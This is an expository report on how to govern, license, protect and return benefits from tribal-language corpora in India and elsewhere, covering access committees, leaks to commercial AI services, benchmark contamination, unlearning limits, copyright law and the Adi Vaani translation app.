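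Communities that understand the choice may still prefer openness. Most respondents to the survey by Mager and colleagues reported no restriction on sharing their language with outsiders. That isn't the same as approving an unrestricted dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that every tribal language needs protection from strangers. An outside team that restricts access to everyday sentences against the speakers' wishes also takes a decision away from them.

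### Different terms for different parts of a corpus

A team can set different levels of access for different parts of its data. In the Bhili corpus, translated news and textbooks carry little risk, and releasing them widely would help developers include the language. CC BY-SA would be reasonable for those sentences if the translators and the assemblies consulted agree and the licences on the Hindi originals allow it. Gated access with a separate licence for companies is the better choice for speakers who want a share of commercial income.

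The folklore and songs that the team plans to add need stricter terms. Each group of singers should set these terms separately for listening and for training. Recordings of everyday sentences fall in between, because people can clone a voice from them. Gated access with a ban on speech synthesis seems the safest starting point for these recordings.

The 1,000 test sentences are a special case, because releasing them openly could put them into training data by accident. The team can keep the reference translations private and score other people's models on request, while publishing a few examples to show what the test is like.

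However the data is divided, the team should set a date to review the division with the people who made the recordings. Two years is long enough to see who has applied, who gave up and whether anyone built something speakers use. The parts that caused no trouble can then become more open.

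## Running restricted access and enforcing its limits

Once a community or research team restricts part of a corpus, someone has to answer applications, write agreements and notice when the data appear elsewhere. Singh and colleagues offer the Bhili corpus, BHEPC, on request but without a published procedure, so applicants can't tell what they would need to show, and Bhili speakers can't find out who already has the sentences.

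### From application to renewal

Two pages are enough for an application form. Applicants should name everyone who will handle the files, describe what they will build, state who is paying and what the payer will receive, and list any outside service that will process the text. They should also say what will remain when the project ends, because people often plan to delete the data and forget about the models.

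A named committee should then decide on each application. For Bhili it might have five members: three speakers chosen by the assemblies and teachers' associations, one member of the research team and one outside researcher. With three votes, the speakers can refuse an application that the researchers favour. Two members could approve routine requests from speakers, schools and previous users, leaving the full committee to consider requests from companies and requests for voice recordings or songs. The committee should reply within 30 days and give reasons, and a failure to reply should never count as approval.

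Reviewing access applications costs money every year. If five committee members each spend three hours on each of 20 applications a year, the work takes 300 hours and costs $1,500 at $5 an hour, plus a record keeper's wages. This is small compared with the cost of translation, but the committee is usually needed long after the research grant ends.

An officer with the authority to bind the university needs to sign the agreement, since students and even professors often lack that authority. The holder then sends each named user a personal, encrypted link that stops working after a few days. Each copy can include a fingerprint of perhaps 20 extra Bhili sentences that appear in no other copy. If those sentences turn up on a public website, the holder knows whose copy leaked. The holder should tell users that their copy has a fingerprint, but not which sentences form it.

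Keeping songs and personal stories on the holder's server is safer than sending out copies. Users run their programs there and take away only results that someone has checked. The holder then has to pay for the computing, and researchers find it harder to investigate unexpected results.

The holder's log should show who received which version, when, for what purpose and until what date. Without it, the team won't know which users to tell when a speaker withdraws a recording and it has to be deleted. Access might last 12 months. To renew it, a user would report what they built and whether anyone else received the data. A user who doesn't renew would delete the files and sign a statement confirming the deletion.

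### Clauses on copies, models and deletion

| Matter | What the agreement should require |
|---|---|
| Redistribution | Only named users may hold the files, and their collaborators must apply separately |
| Outside services | Users send no text or audio to a commercial AI service without written approval of the service, account type and retention period |
| Trained models | Users keep models within the approved purpose, and need new permission to sell them, transfer them or publish their weights |
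| Synthetic data | Users label text or speech from those models as machine-made and apply the corpus's own terms to it |
| Test sentences | Users never train on them or publish the reference translations |
| Deletion | Users delete all copies, including backups, within 30 days of expiry or notice, and retrain or retire affected models by a stated date |
| Breach | Users report a leak within three days, and the holder can end access at once |
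| Change of circumstances | Users reapply if their sponsor, employer or purpose changes |

The "weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The synthetic-data clause is the easiest to overlook. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) describes corpora in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages, that researchers generated with commercial models and plan to release under CC BY. The researchers acknowledge that the models learned from communities' data, often without explicit consent, and hope to return that knowledge to the communities. But someone with a model trained on restricted Bhili data could use the same method to publish thousands of Bhili sentences under an open licence without copying any of the corpus.

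The agreement also needs a remedy for breaches, because a community may struggle to prove how much a leak harmed it. The agreement can set the compensation in advance, although a court may reduce an amount it considers excessive.

### An application with a corporate sponsor

Suppose a university laboratory applies to use 20,000 restricted Bhili sentences for a year. It wants to train a translation model, publish the weights on Hugging Face and compare the model with two commercial ones. A phone company is contributing ₹5 million, and in return it will receive the model six months before anyone else and may install it on its phones. The laboratory describes the whole project as academic research.

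The committee considers the four parts separately.

| Request | Decision | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train and study a translation model | Approved for 12 months | Three named people may hold the files |
| Give the sponsor the model early | Refused | The company needs its own commercial agreement |
| Publish the weights | Postponed | Speakers will test the model first, and nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them |
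| Test two commercial models | Approved for 200 sentences | The laboratory must use an account that bars training and keeps no prompts |

The laboratory now has to renegotiate with its sponsor. The company could still pay for the research and read the results when everyone else does, but it chooses to apply for a commercial licence. The committee then checks each speaker's consent record and contacts those who asked to approve commercial uses individually. Three refuse, so the laboratory can't train the company's version of the model on their sentences. Training two models is inconvenient, but using a single model for both purposes would break the promise to those three speakers.

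In the seventh month, a doctoral student leaves for a job at the phone company. The committee ends her access, and the laboratory confirms that she has deleted her copy. At the end of the year, the laboratory deletes its own files but asks to keep the research model for two years so that others can check its paper. The committee agrees, provided the model stays on the university's server.

A laboratory that can choose its language might avoid these requirements by working on a different one. The committee can reduce that risk by publishing model answers and a standard agreement, so applicants know the likely terms before they negotiate with a sponsor.

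### How restricted data escape

Many leaks will probably come from well-meaning people. For example, a researcher might upload code so that others can repeat an experiment and include the data folder by mistake. If other users copy the folder before anyone notices, deleting the original doesn't remove their copies. An approved user may also send the files to a colleague who never saw the agreement. The holder can search public repositories every month for fingerprint sentences, but this won't find private copies.

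Web scrapers can collect whatever a project has put online, including sample sentences and dictionary entries. *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026), an article about the Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence, treats extraction for language models as a problem for all digital archives. A website's owner can use a robots file to ask automated crawlers to stay away. The crawl of Northern Sámi pages for *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024) respected these files, but other developers can ignore them because they are only requests. The owner also decides what the file says, so a speaker whose story appears on someone else's site has no control over it. Requiring a login is a stronger barrier.

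Publishing a fine-tuned model can expose the data too. Models sometimes memorise sentences, especially ones that appear often in training, and anyone with the weights can keep prompting the model until it outputs some of them. A public translation tool poses a smaller risk of this kind, which its operator can reduce by limiting the number of requests.

### The Bhili sentences sent to GPT and Gemini

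A project can also give away restricted data when it tests other people's models. Singh and colleagues tested three GPT models from OpenAI and two Gemini models from Google on translation in both directions between Bhili and Hindi and between Bhili and English, with zero, five or ten worked examples in each prompt. To test both directions between Bhili and Hindi, they had to send each Bhili sentence in one request and its Hindi counterpart in another, so both companies received both halves of every test pair. The worked examples were chosen at random from the training set and included each sentence together with its translation.

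How much of the training set left the team's hands depends on a detail missing from the paper. If the team reused the same few examples throughout, very little did. If it drew new ones for each of the 1,000 test sentences, each model received 1,000 × 4 × (5 + 10), or 60,000, examples. Some would be repeats. With N sentences to choose from and k random draws, the expected number of different sentences is approximately:

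N × (1 − e^(−k/N))

With N = 108,000 and k = 60,000, this gives about 46,000 different sentences for one model. The three GPT models together would have received about 87,600, or 81% of the training set, and the two Gemini models about 72,400. So OpenAI may have received either a few dozen training sentences or most of a corpus that others can get only on request.

What the companies could do with this text depends on the type of account. The table shows their current published terms.

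| Service | Use for training | How long the company keeps prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer service (API) | No, unless the customer opts in | Usually up to 30 days in abuse logs; uploaded files and evaluation sets until the customer deletes them |
| Gemini API, free use | Yes, and human reviewers may read the text | No period stated |
| Gemini API, paid use | No | "A limited period", to detect abuse |
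| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | No, unless the customer permits it | Up to 90 days for suspicious prompts, if the customer is on standard terms |

OpenAI says its rule against training on API data dates from March 2023, well before the Bhili tests. The company may keep logs for longer than 30 days if the law requires it. A US court ordered it to do so for several months in 2025, during a copyright case brought by The New York Times.

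The position with Google is less certain. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) let the company use text from free accounts to develop its products, and warn users not to submit confidential material. Its May 2024 terms made the same distinction between free and paid use. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom now get the paid-account protections even on free accounts, but users in India don't. Singh and colleagues cite Vertex AI pages for the Gemini models, which suggests they used the business service, but they don't say so. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* rules out training on customers' data without permission.

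Both companies most likely held some Bhili text for a limited time and trained no models on it. The tests were also academic research, which the corpus's terms allow. But a speaker who heard that only researchers would receive the sentences could fairly object to finding them in a company's logs. The paper should have stated the account type, the retention setting and the number of sentences sent.

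*Prompt and circumstance* (2025), a study of using language models to label the parts of words, used only data that was already open. According to its ethics statement, a real fieldwork project would have to consult community members before submitting their data to a language model, and the concerns would be much more serious if the model were closed and run by an outside company. Azin and colleagues also used closed models, but sent them only publicly available literature from the Canadian Arctic. This avoids new disclosures, although published research may contain knowledge that its original holders never agreed to release.

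Zero data retention offers better protection. OpenAI promises eligible customers not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Customers need OpenAI's approval first, and some features, including stored evaluations, don't qualify. Google Cloud keeps logs of all prompts to the newest OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models for up to 30 days, unless the model's provider approves an exemption. A team can also ask OpenAI to store its text in India, but the company may still process it elsewhere.

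A team that does not want to send out any data can test models with published weights on its own computers. If it needs to compare them with a commercial model, it should send a small sample of text that the community would be content to see published. It should include no worked examples, or only ones that speakers have cleared for release.

### Keeping the test sentences out of training

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model has been trained on the test questions or answers. Suppose a model can translate 40% of unfamiliar sentences well. If it has memorised the answers to 200 of 1,000 test sentences, it will get those right along with about 320 of the other 800, for a score of 52%. A clinic that chose the model because of that score would find that it translates only about 40% of new sentences well.

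One result in BHEPC needs checking. Singh and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 textbook sentences and tested it on other textbook sentences. Its English-to-Bhili translations scored 87 out of 100 for overlap with the reference translations, but its Hindi-to-Bhili translations scored only 30. No other English-to-Bhili result in that experiment exceeded 44. A score of 87 means the output matched the references almost word for word, which is surprising in a language with so much variation. The same sentences may have appeared in both the training and test data, the textbooks may be very repetitive, or the figure may be a mistake. Someone with access to the files could probably check this in an afternoon.

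The Hindi source sentences pose a further problem because they were already public, so commercial models may have been trained on them. These sentences are the reference answers when a model translates Bhili into Hindi. Having trained on them could raise a model's score a little, though its much greater exposure to Hindi probably explains most of its advantage in that direction.

The team puts a marker string, a long random sequence of letters and digits, in every test file. Honest developers can then avoid contamination by removing any document containing the string from their training data. If a finished model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on the file. A model that can't complete it may still have been trained on the test sentences, because someone may have copied them without the marker.

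A held-back test set gives stronger protection. Speakers translate new sentences that the team never publishes or sends to anyone. A set of 500 sentences would cost about $1,155 at the $2.31 a sentence estimated earlier for a small Bhili corpus, so a funded project could replace the set every year or two.

The team can test models on those sentences using a private server, where developers upload a model and receive only its score. Limiting each developer to a couple of attempts a month stops them from repeatedly adjusting a model until it suits the hidden answers. This doesn't work for most commercial models, because companies won't hand over their weights and the team has to send them the sentences instead. The team should keep a separate set of sentences for commercial tests and treat that set as disclosed after its first use.

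### Contracts, copyright and collective rights

If a laboratory posts a restricted corpus online and a company downloads it, the holder can pursue the laboratory for breaking the access agreement. The company never signed that agreement, so a claim against it usually needs another basis, such as copyright or protection for confidential information.

Speakers may not own the copyright in the data they provide. In India, an employer normally owns what its employees write at work, the government owns works made under its direction, and the producer of a sound recording owns its copyright. Performers have some separate rights. So a ministry or university may hold most of the rights in a Bhili corpus, and the village that supplied the stories may hold none. If a community wants to be able to sue, the founding agreement should give the copyright, or an exclusive licence, to a legal body that the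 community controls.

Few legal systems recognise a people's collective right to control data in its language. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) describes Colombia's Law 1381 as recognising Indigenous communities' rights to control their intellectual property, including language data. International agreements on AI have added little. Spotted Elk reports for ICT, an Indigenous affairs news outlet, that the United Nations' 2024 Global Digital Compact contains no protections for Indigenous data.

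### Text and data mining in the EU and India

Copyright owners also have limited power to stop AI training in the European Union. Its 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse large amounts of material. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone copy and mine such works for any purpose, including commercial use, unless the rights holder has expressly opted out. The opt-out for online material should be machine-readable.

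Only the rights holder can opt out under Article 4, so speakers who don't own the copyright depend on a publisher or university to do it for them. Article 3 has no opt-out, and the directive makes contract terms that contradict that article unenforceable. If a Bhili archive gives a German university lawful access to recordings, it may therefore be unable to enforce a clause forbidding all text and data mining for research. The archive can still refuse access, or keep the files on its own server.

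Governments of smaller countries may want more text to be available. IEŚ (2026), a Polish research institute, reported in January that Estonia was preparing to amend its law so that developers could train AI on all public text without an opt-out. The institute presents the change as urgent because, by one estimate, 63% of Estonian users receive wrong or distorted answers from the most popular language models. Estonian speakers elect the parliament that will decide, but most tribal peoples are a minority in the state that makes such choices for them.

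India has no general exception for text and data mining. In December 2025, a committee of its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed. Rights holders couldn't refuse this use but would receive royalties, which a central body would collect from developers who earned revenue from their models.

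The proposal could get professional authors paid for uses that now earn them nothing, but it would suit tribal communities much less well. A traditional song with no known author has no obvious copyright owner to receive royalties, and a community that objects to the training itself could not veto the use of published material. Restricting access would become more important, because the proposal covers only works that a developer has lawfully accessed. A community could still withhold an unpublished recording, but if it published a book of stories, it might have no way to keep the book out of training.

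### The Algonquian demand for deletion

After a leak, a data holder can demand deletion, as the Algonquian Dictionaries Project did when it told AI repositories to delete its extracted data. The project covers a family of Indigenous languages in North America. Azin and colleagues mention the case briefly, citing another publication, and don't say whether the repositories complied or whether anyone had already trained a model on the data.

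The approach is worth copying even without a known result. A repository's operator can remove a file quickly, and often does so to avoid a dispute, so the holder may not need to go to court. A dated policy against data mining strengthens a removal request, as do fingerprint sentences that identify the copy. The holder should also ask the operator which other copies and models list the file as a source, and can then write to their developers before the data spread further.

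### The dispute over Sámi corpora

Norway's collection of Sámi texts raises the question of whether texts that writers shared for one kind of technology may be used for another. UiT The Arctic University of Norway and the Norwegian Sámi Parliament have been collecting texts in the Sámi languages since at least 2006. *The Ethical Question* (Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting corpus, SIKOR. The public part of the corpus is mostly administrative text, while the closed part contains copyrighted work that the team obtained through agreements with publishers, newspapers, broadcasters and individual writers. The newspaper *Ávvir* donated every issue from 1996 onwards.

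Most writers were willing to share their work if developers used it only to build language tools and didn't publish it in full. In return, the developers promised to make the tools publicly available. This exchange is much clearer than "academic and non-commercial purposes" because writers know what they will get back, but it leaves open whether a large language model counts as a tool. Such a model can be free and useful, but unlike a spelling checker, it can write new text and may repeat passages from its training data. Wiechetek and colleagues insist that later developers keep to the original agreements. The safest reading is that a generative model needs fresh permission from the writers.

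They also doubt that the corpora are good enough. South Sámi has at most about 500 speakers and a corpus of 2 million words. The smallest corpus they knew to have supported a usable large language model was Icelandic, with 2.7 billion words. About 13% of the South Sámi sentences contain at least one misspelt or non-existent word. Many of the writers learned the language at school, and translated texts often follow Norwegian or Swedish phrasing. A model would learn these patterns, and its output could then become a large share of the text available for training the next model.

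Wiechetek and colleagues tested an Estonian translation system on a news report about Sámi protests against wind farms. The report stated that the Norwegian government had described the wind farms as a human rights violation, but in the South Sámi translation, the government seemed to be accusing others of violating human rights. The translation also had basic grammatical errors throughout the opening paragraphs. The test dates from 2023, so it can't show how well current models write South Sámi, but the shortage of good text is harder to fix.

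Other researchers put more weight on the harm of being left out. Paul, Buckchash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a More Inclusive AI*, argue that Sámi speakers face digital marginalisation and urge machine-learning researchers to work on Sámi language models. Three of the four researchers work at the same university as Wiechetek. *Small Languages, Big Models* used SIKOR's public part and a web crawl of about 13 million words as training data, which left the agreements on SIKOR's closed part intact. Sámi AI Lab, a collective based partly at the Sámi University of Applied Sciences, releases datasets and trained models under CC BY.

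The two sides are closer than this suggests. Wiechetek and colleagues report that text generation and machine translation are among the tools most wanted by the communities they work with. The researchers want native speakers to check the data and output, and Sámi communities to decide what counts as good language.

They are sceptical of relying on licences such as Te Hiku Media's, because asking a small team for permission is impractical for many open-source developers, and large companies that have ignored copyright are unlikely to respect a new licence. The risk that companies will ignore a licence is a strong argument for controlling access to the files themselves. SIKOR's writers have some protection even from those companies, because their full texts aren't available to download.

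### Removing data from a trained model

During training, each sentence slightly changes a huge number of the model's weights, and later sentences change the same weights again. The sentences therefore aren't stored in separate places, and nobody can simply look up which part of each weight came from one speaker.

Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that adjust a finished model until it stops producing unwanted material, but these can hide information without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of quantizing a model after unlearning, which means storing each weight with less precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Before quantization, models that had gone through unlearning methods designed to preserve their general abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they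 were supposed to forget. After quantization to four bits per weight, they retained 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding reversed much of it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that a small amount of further training could also bring back supposedly forgotten material.

A developer who uses unlearning should therefore not tell speakers that their words are gone from the model. Unlearning may still make the model less likely to recite a private story while the developer prepares a replacement model.

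Retraining a small translation model without the data is often practical. Singh and colleagues report that training their models took between 6 and 48 hours, depending on the model and the amount of data. They started from existing multilingual models, so to remove a translator's sentences they would return to the original model and repeat their training without them. A developer is unlikely to retrain a general model that took months to train over a few hundred Bhili sentences.

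A team can make later removal easier by training with a technique such as LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and stores what it learns from new data in a small add-on file. If each singer group's recordings have their own add-on, deleting that file completely removes their influence from the system. However, each add-on benefits less from the other groups' recordings, so quality may suffer, and the team can't delete copies that outsiders have downloaded.

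The holder should give each retrained model a new version number, switch off the old one and tell users to replace it. Fingerprint sentences can help to check whether an outside laboratory has also retrained its model without the data. If the new model still predicts those sentences much better than similar Bhili sentences it was never trained on, the laboratory probably hasn't removed the data.

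## Returning benefits to the community and measuring them

A project can pay its translators well and carefully protect their sentences, yet give the community nothing it can use. Sugdu Potai, a primary-school teacher in central India, spent about a year translating Hindi sentences into Gondi for Adi Vaani, the Indian government's translation service for tribal languages. The Star's *India launches AI app to save its many tribal languages* (2025) reports that Potai had no exhaustive dictionary and sometimes asked elders for Gondi equivalents of words such as "discipline", which speakers now usually express in Hindi. Any wages and new skills went to Potai, and the elders and the school's pupils benefit only if the project shares those words with them, perhaps in a dictionary the school can keep.

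### Five kinds of return

| Return | For individual translators | For the community | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the data | A record of their own work | Recordings and texts to keep and reuse | Whether a speaker outside the project can find and open a given recording without the team's help |
| Dictionaries and teaching material | A reference for later jobs | Lessons in the language | How many classrooms still use the material after a year, and what pupils can read |
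| Working tools | Faster drafting, or less work | Easier dealings with clinics, schools and offices | Share of real tasks that speakers complete correctly with the tool |
| Jobs and skills | Wages and experience | People who can run the next project | How many trainees have paid language work a year later, and whether any can correct the model themselves |
| Income | Wages and royalties | Fees that go to a fund the community controls | Amounts received, with separate totals for workers and the fund |

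Individual and community benefits can conflict. A good translation tool may help thousands of people at clinics but reduce demand for human translators, including those who supplied its data. A project should report the two effects separately, because a single total would hide the translators' loss.

Returned data may also arrive in a form few people can use. The *Encyclopaedia Mundarica*, a multi-volume work on the language and culture of the Munda people, is online only as scanned pages. Hercules Singh Munda, a native Mundari speaker who founded a language-learning platform, complained to The Star that nobody can search it for "mango", which leaves it with "zero utility value". That criticism is too harsh, because people can still read the pages, but a teacher would get even less use from 100,000 sentences in a developer's file format. Making the encyclopaedia searchable would probably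 help Mundari learners sooner than building a new model, and at much lower cost.

The ministry's planned repository could help return benefits to communities, since Hindustan Times reports that it will bring linguistic research and dictionaries together on one platform. The ministry could test it by asking teachers in several villages to look up ten words and download a story. Places with poor internet connections would need printed or offline copies.

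Adi Vaani offers more than 300 primers, which are basic books for learning a language. Counting them measures how much material exists, but a primer is unlikely to get much use where no school teaches the language. Ajit Munda, an assistant professor in Ranchi who contributed to Adi Vaani as a Mundari expert, welcomed the service but wanted the government to ensure that Jharkhand's schools also teach tribal languages.

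Skills are harder to trace. *IIITH Plays Key Role In Adi Vaani*, published by IIIT Hyderabad, one of the technical institutes that helped build the service, describes native speakers correcting machine-generated Santali text and spending long periods at the institute to record speech. It names the professors and research scholars who worked on the project but none of these speakers. The work may have given the speakers useful experience, but the Santali community would benefit for longer if some of its members could correct and retrain the model after the institute's funding ended.

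### Adi Vaani's first year

The Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched a test version of Adi Vaani on 1 September 2025. The app translated text and speech between Hindi, English and four tribal languages: Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi. By November 2026 it offered text translation in nine tribal languages, according to the government factsheet that IANS reported, and was working with 13 in total. It also subtitles videos and turns images of printed pages into text. By the launch, the institute in Hyderabad had built synthetic voices for Santali, Mundari and Bhili, which matter for people who speak a language but don't read it.

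By 15 October 2026, the state Tribal Research Institutes had contributed 1.39 million sentences, an average of 139,000 for each of ten languages, compared with a target of 100,000 sentence pairs. The factsheet gives no breakdown, so one language may have far more than another. The 300 hours of speech contributed would average only 30 per language if they covered the same ten, well short of the target of 100. For mainly oral languages, the shortage of speech probably matters more to speakers than the surplus of text.

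These totals measure what communities have given to the project. The figures in the factsheet that come closest to measuring benefit are over 35,000 Android downloads and around 6,500 monthly users. The 2011 census counted 10.4 million people under Bhili and its related varieties, so even if every monthly user spoke Bhili, they would make up only about one in 1,600 of that population.

A translation app can be useful even if few people download it, because one health worker could use it with 50 patients and a family may share one phone. Download counts can also exaggerate the benefit, because they include officials, students and curious outsiders, as well as people who deleted the app after one bad translation. They can't show which language a person chose, whether the translation was right or whether it helped.

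The ministry could publish much better figures without storing what anyone typed. For each language, it could report how many people return after three months, which direction they translate, and how many of their corrections it accepts. According to a copy of its website (Adi Vaani, 2025), the service invites registered users to suggest words and improvements for language experts to review. The number of accepted suggestions would show whether speakers can influence the service.

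Hindustan Times' *AdiVaani* (2026) describes a government plan to go beyond nine tribal languages and get hundreds online. Adi Vaani added five in a little over 14 months, and at that pace it would need more than 20 years to reach 100. Later languages may also be harder to add. Udaya Narayana Singh, a former director of the Central Institute of Indian Languages, told The Star that many Indian mother tongues have fewer than 5,000 speakers and no earlier documentation, recordings or translated government material. For some of them, a good dictionary and a set of recordings may be a more realistic benefit than a translation app.

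### What speakers and officials have said

Accounts from ordinary tribal users are hard to find. The most informative independent report is a Straits Times article carried by The Star, written about five weeks after the launch. In it, Gayatri Netam, joint director of the Chhattisgarh institute that helped to develop the Gondi feature, said that it produced wrong translations as often as seven times out of ten. Netam had no obvious reason to understate the feature's quality, so the admission is credible. However, the figure is one official's estimate, not the result of a published test, and the developers may have improved the model since.

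The report also found that the service covered only one variety each of Gondi and Santali, so speakers from other states might not understand even a correct translation.

The article mostly quotes contributors, developers and language specialists. A farmer trying to read a crop insurance notice might judge the service differently, but neither the ministry nor an outside researcher appears to have published a survey of such users.

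A survey of this kind wouldn't be expensive. Researchers could visit ten villages and ask 200 Bhili speakers to use a notice to work out when a clinic opens and which papers to bring. Half would use Adi Vaani, and half would do what they normally do, which may be to ask a relative who reads Hindi. If 70 people in the first group and 65 in the second got both answers right, the app would have made little difference to accuracy, though it may still spare someone from showing a private letter to a neighbour. The researchers should choose participants from everyone in each village, because recruiting through the app would miss people who had stopped using it.

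### How chrF++ scores a translation

Developers usually judge translation models with automatic scores, which are much cheaper than surveys. Singh and colleagues mainly used chrF++, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human reference translation. The score counts matching runs of one to six characters, single words and pairs of words. Precision (P) is the share of the output's pieces that also appear in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's pieces that appear in the output. After averaging each over the different lengths, chrF++ combines them in a formula that gives recall more weight:

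chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

Counting characters suits a language like Bhili because a word with a slightly different ending or spelling still earns partial credit. But the score doesn't measure meaning. The English reference for one Bhili test sentence is "I have pain in my teeth", and the model translated it as "My teeth are not working". On single words alone, that output scores 34. The sentence "I have no pain in my teeth" would score 97, although it reverses the meaning and would be far less useful to a dentist.

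Human ratings also show this weakness. For each direction of translation, two bilingual experts marked errors in 250 segments (usually sentences). The correlation between chrF++ and their judgements was 0.45 for Bhili into Hindi and 0.38 for Bhili into English, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. It was lower for translation into Bhili, at 0.30 from Hindi and 0.22 from English. These correlations are for individual segments. An average score over 1,000 sentences is a better guide to which of two models is stronger, but a nurse can't use it to judge whether a particular translation is reliable.

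### Whether the Bhili data improved translation

The best overall model in the Bhili tests was NLLB-200, an open translation model that the team fine-tuned on the BHEPC corpus. The table compares it with GPT-4.5, the strongest commercial model tested, which received ten example translations in each prompt.

| Direction | Fine-tuned NLLB-200 | GPT-4.5 with ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi to Bhili | 42.27 | 31.23 |
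| Bhili to Hindi | 60.62 | 49.65 |
| English to Bhili | 35.18 | 27.12 |
| Bhili to English | 53.00 | 45.16 |

Another fine-tuned model, mT5-base, scored 42.83 when translating from Hindi into Bhili, slightly higher than NLLB-200. With 600 million parameters, the NLLB version is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so a community could keep its own copy and use it without sending anything to a company.

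The comparison with GPT-4.5 is somewhat uneven, because NLLB-200 had trained on 108,000 sentences from the same kinds of source as the test and had learned the team's spelling conventions, while GPT-4.5 saw ten examples. But spelling probably doesn't explain most of the difference, since NLLB-200 also led by 11 points when translating into Hindi, which has a standard spelling.

The Llama-3-8B results are clearer evidence because the team tested the model with and without fine-tuning. When translating Hindi into Bhili, it scored 7.50 with no examples, 15.65 with ten and 27.89 after fine-tuning. When translating Bhili into Hindi, its score rose from 21.23 with no examples to 35.21 after fine-tuning. Gemma-2-9B's score, however, fell from 30.50 to 28.67 when translating Bhili into English. Still, most of the evidence supports the conclusion that the translators' work made better Bhili translation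 possible.

The size of the differences is less certain, partly because the team ran each fine-tuning only once. For translation from Hindi into Bhili, the main results put NLLB-200 almost 19 points ahead of the BLOOMZ model, but the significance tests put it about 6 points ahead. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. An appendix also describes GPT-4.5 as substantially ahead of open models, which contradicts the scores in the table above.

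All these results date from 2025. OpenAI, Google and other developers have since released much stronger models, and Singh and colleagues do not appear to have published a new test. GPT-4.5's scores therefore can't show whether a current general model would still score lower than the small Bhili one. Before paying for another round of fine-tuning, a team should test current models on fresh sentences and have speakers rate the output.

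### Why translation into Bhili matters most to speakers

In the table, both models score much lower when translating into Bhili than out of it. The scores exaggerate the difference in quality, because a correct Bhili sentence can lose points for using a different spelling or a neighbouring village's word. But the difference is real, since the human reviewers also found more serious vocabulary errors in translations into Bhili.

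The person who depends on a translation usually can't check it against the original. An imperfect Hindi translation of a Bhili speaker's symptoms can still be useful because the doctor can ask another question. But a patient who knows no Hindi may not realise that anything is missing when the doctor's instructions are translated poorly into Bhili. Errors occur in both directions. For example, the model translated a Bhili sentence meaning "We need to do exercise" into English as "Shall we just do the math work?"

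Adi Vaani's website recommends that users verify official and legal documents with certified translators. This is sensible advice, but the people who most need the app are likely to be those who can't easily reach a certified Bhili translator. For medicine doses, benefit rules and court dates, the service could offer a fixed set of messages that speakers have checked, and use machine translation only for less risky text.

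### Fluent but false recipes

Joshi and colleagues found a different problem when they tested six general AI models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on ELR-1000, the collection of recipes from eastern India. The models translated whole recipes into English. Two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, then compared each translation with a human one and scored the model's version from 1 to 5 on accuracy of meaning, fluency, ease of understanding and cultural fit. People checked a sample of the scores, especially where the two scoring models disagreed.

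Models consistently scored higher on fluency than on accuracy. For the hardest languages, Bodo and Kaman Mishmi, they invented different recipes in good English, turning Bodo silkworm dishes into mushroom or meat dishes. They also repeatedly translated *jhingi*, a kind of gourd, as prawns or shrimp, which could matter to someone with a shellfish allergy. Joshi and colleagues call such errors "fluent falsehood". They are more dangerous than broken English because a reader who doesn't know the original language has no reason to doubt them.

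The models did much better when the prompt included background on the language and its speakers, sample translations and instructions to preserve cultural details. On some translations, Mistral's model rose from 1, the minimum score, to 4 or more. Gemini had mistranslated a star fruit and fish curry as bamboo shoot and fish. With the fuller prompt, it got the star fruit right but still added a chopping board, which these kitchens almost never have. Communities could therefore improve some tools by writing a few pages of guidance, before anyone collects 100,000 sentences.

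The project translated only three recipes per language for the test, 30 in all, because many contributors spoke only their own language and it hadn't set out to recruit bilingual speakers. That is enough to show that the failure happens, but far too few to rank the languages or estimate an error rate. One of the judges came from the same Gemini family as the top-scoring model, which may have raised that model's score. The test covered only translation into English, so it didn't measure how well the models write Bodo or Ho. The results are from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with current models, though rerunning 30 recipes would take little time.

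### Whether the tools serve speakers

A sceptic might see Adi Vaani as mainly a way for the state to reach tribal people. The Hyderabad institute's account lists awareness of government schemes among its uses, and Vikaspedia's *Adi Vaani* describes the service as the foundation for a future large language model for tribal languages. Companies might build products on such a model. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes the risk that researchers or companies will train AI on Indigenous cultural material without returning any benefit.

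Supporters can reply that speakers need what the state provides. A woman who learns from a government message in Bhili that she qualifies for a pension has benefited, and no company was likely to build the tool for her. Radhika Mamidi, who leads the work in Hyderabad, told The Star that the aim was to reach people in their own language "instead of forcing them to learn Hindi or English". The same model can translate a complaint to an official or a story for a school.

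The reply is convincing if the tool works and people can use it for their own purposes. Government announcements depend on translation into tribal languages, which worked less well than translation out of them in the published Bhili tests, so both the ministry and speakers have an interest in improving it. They may disagree about what to build next. If speakers ask for voice input so that elders can file complaints, and the ministry funds more announcements instead, it is putting its own needs first.

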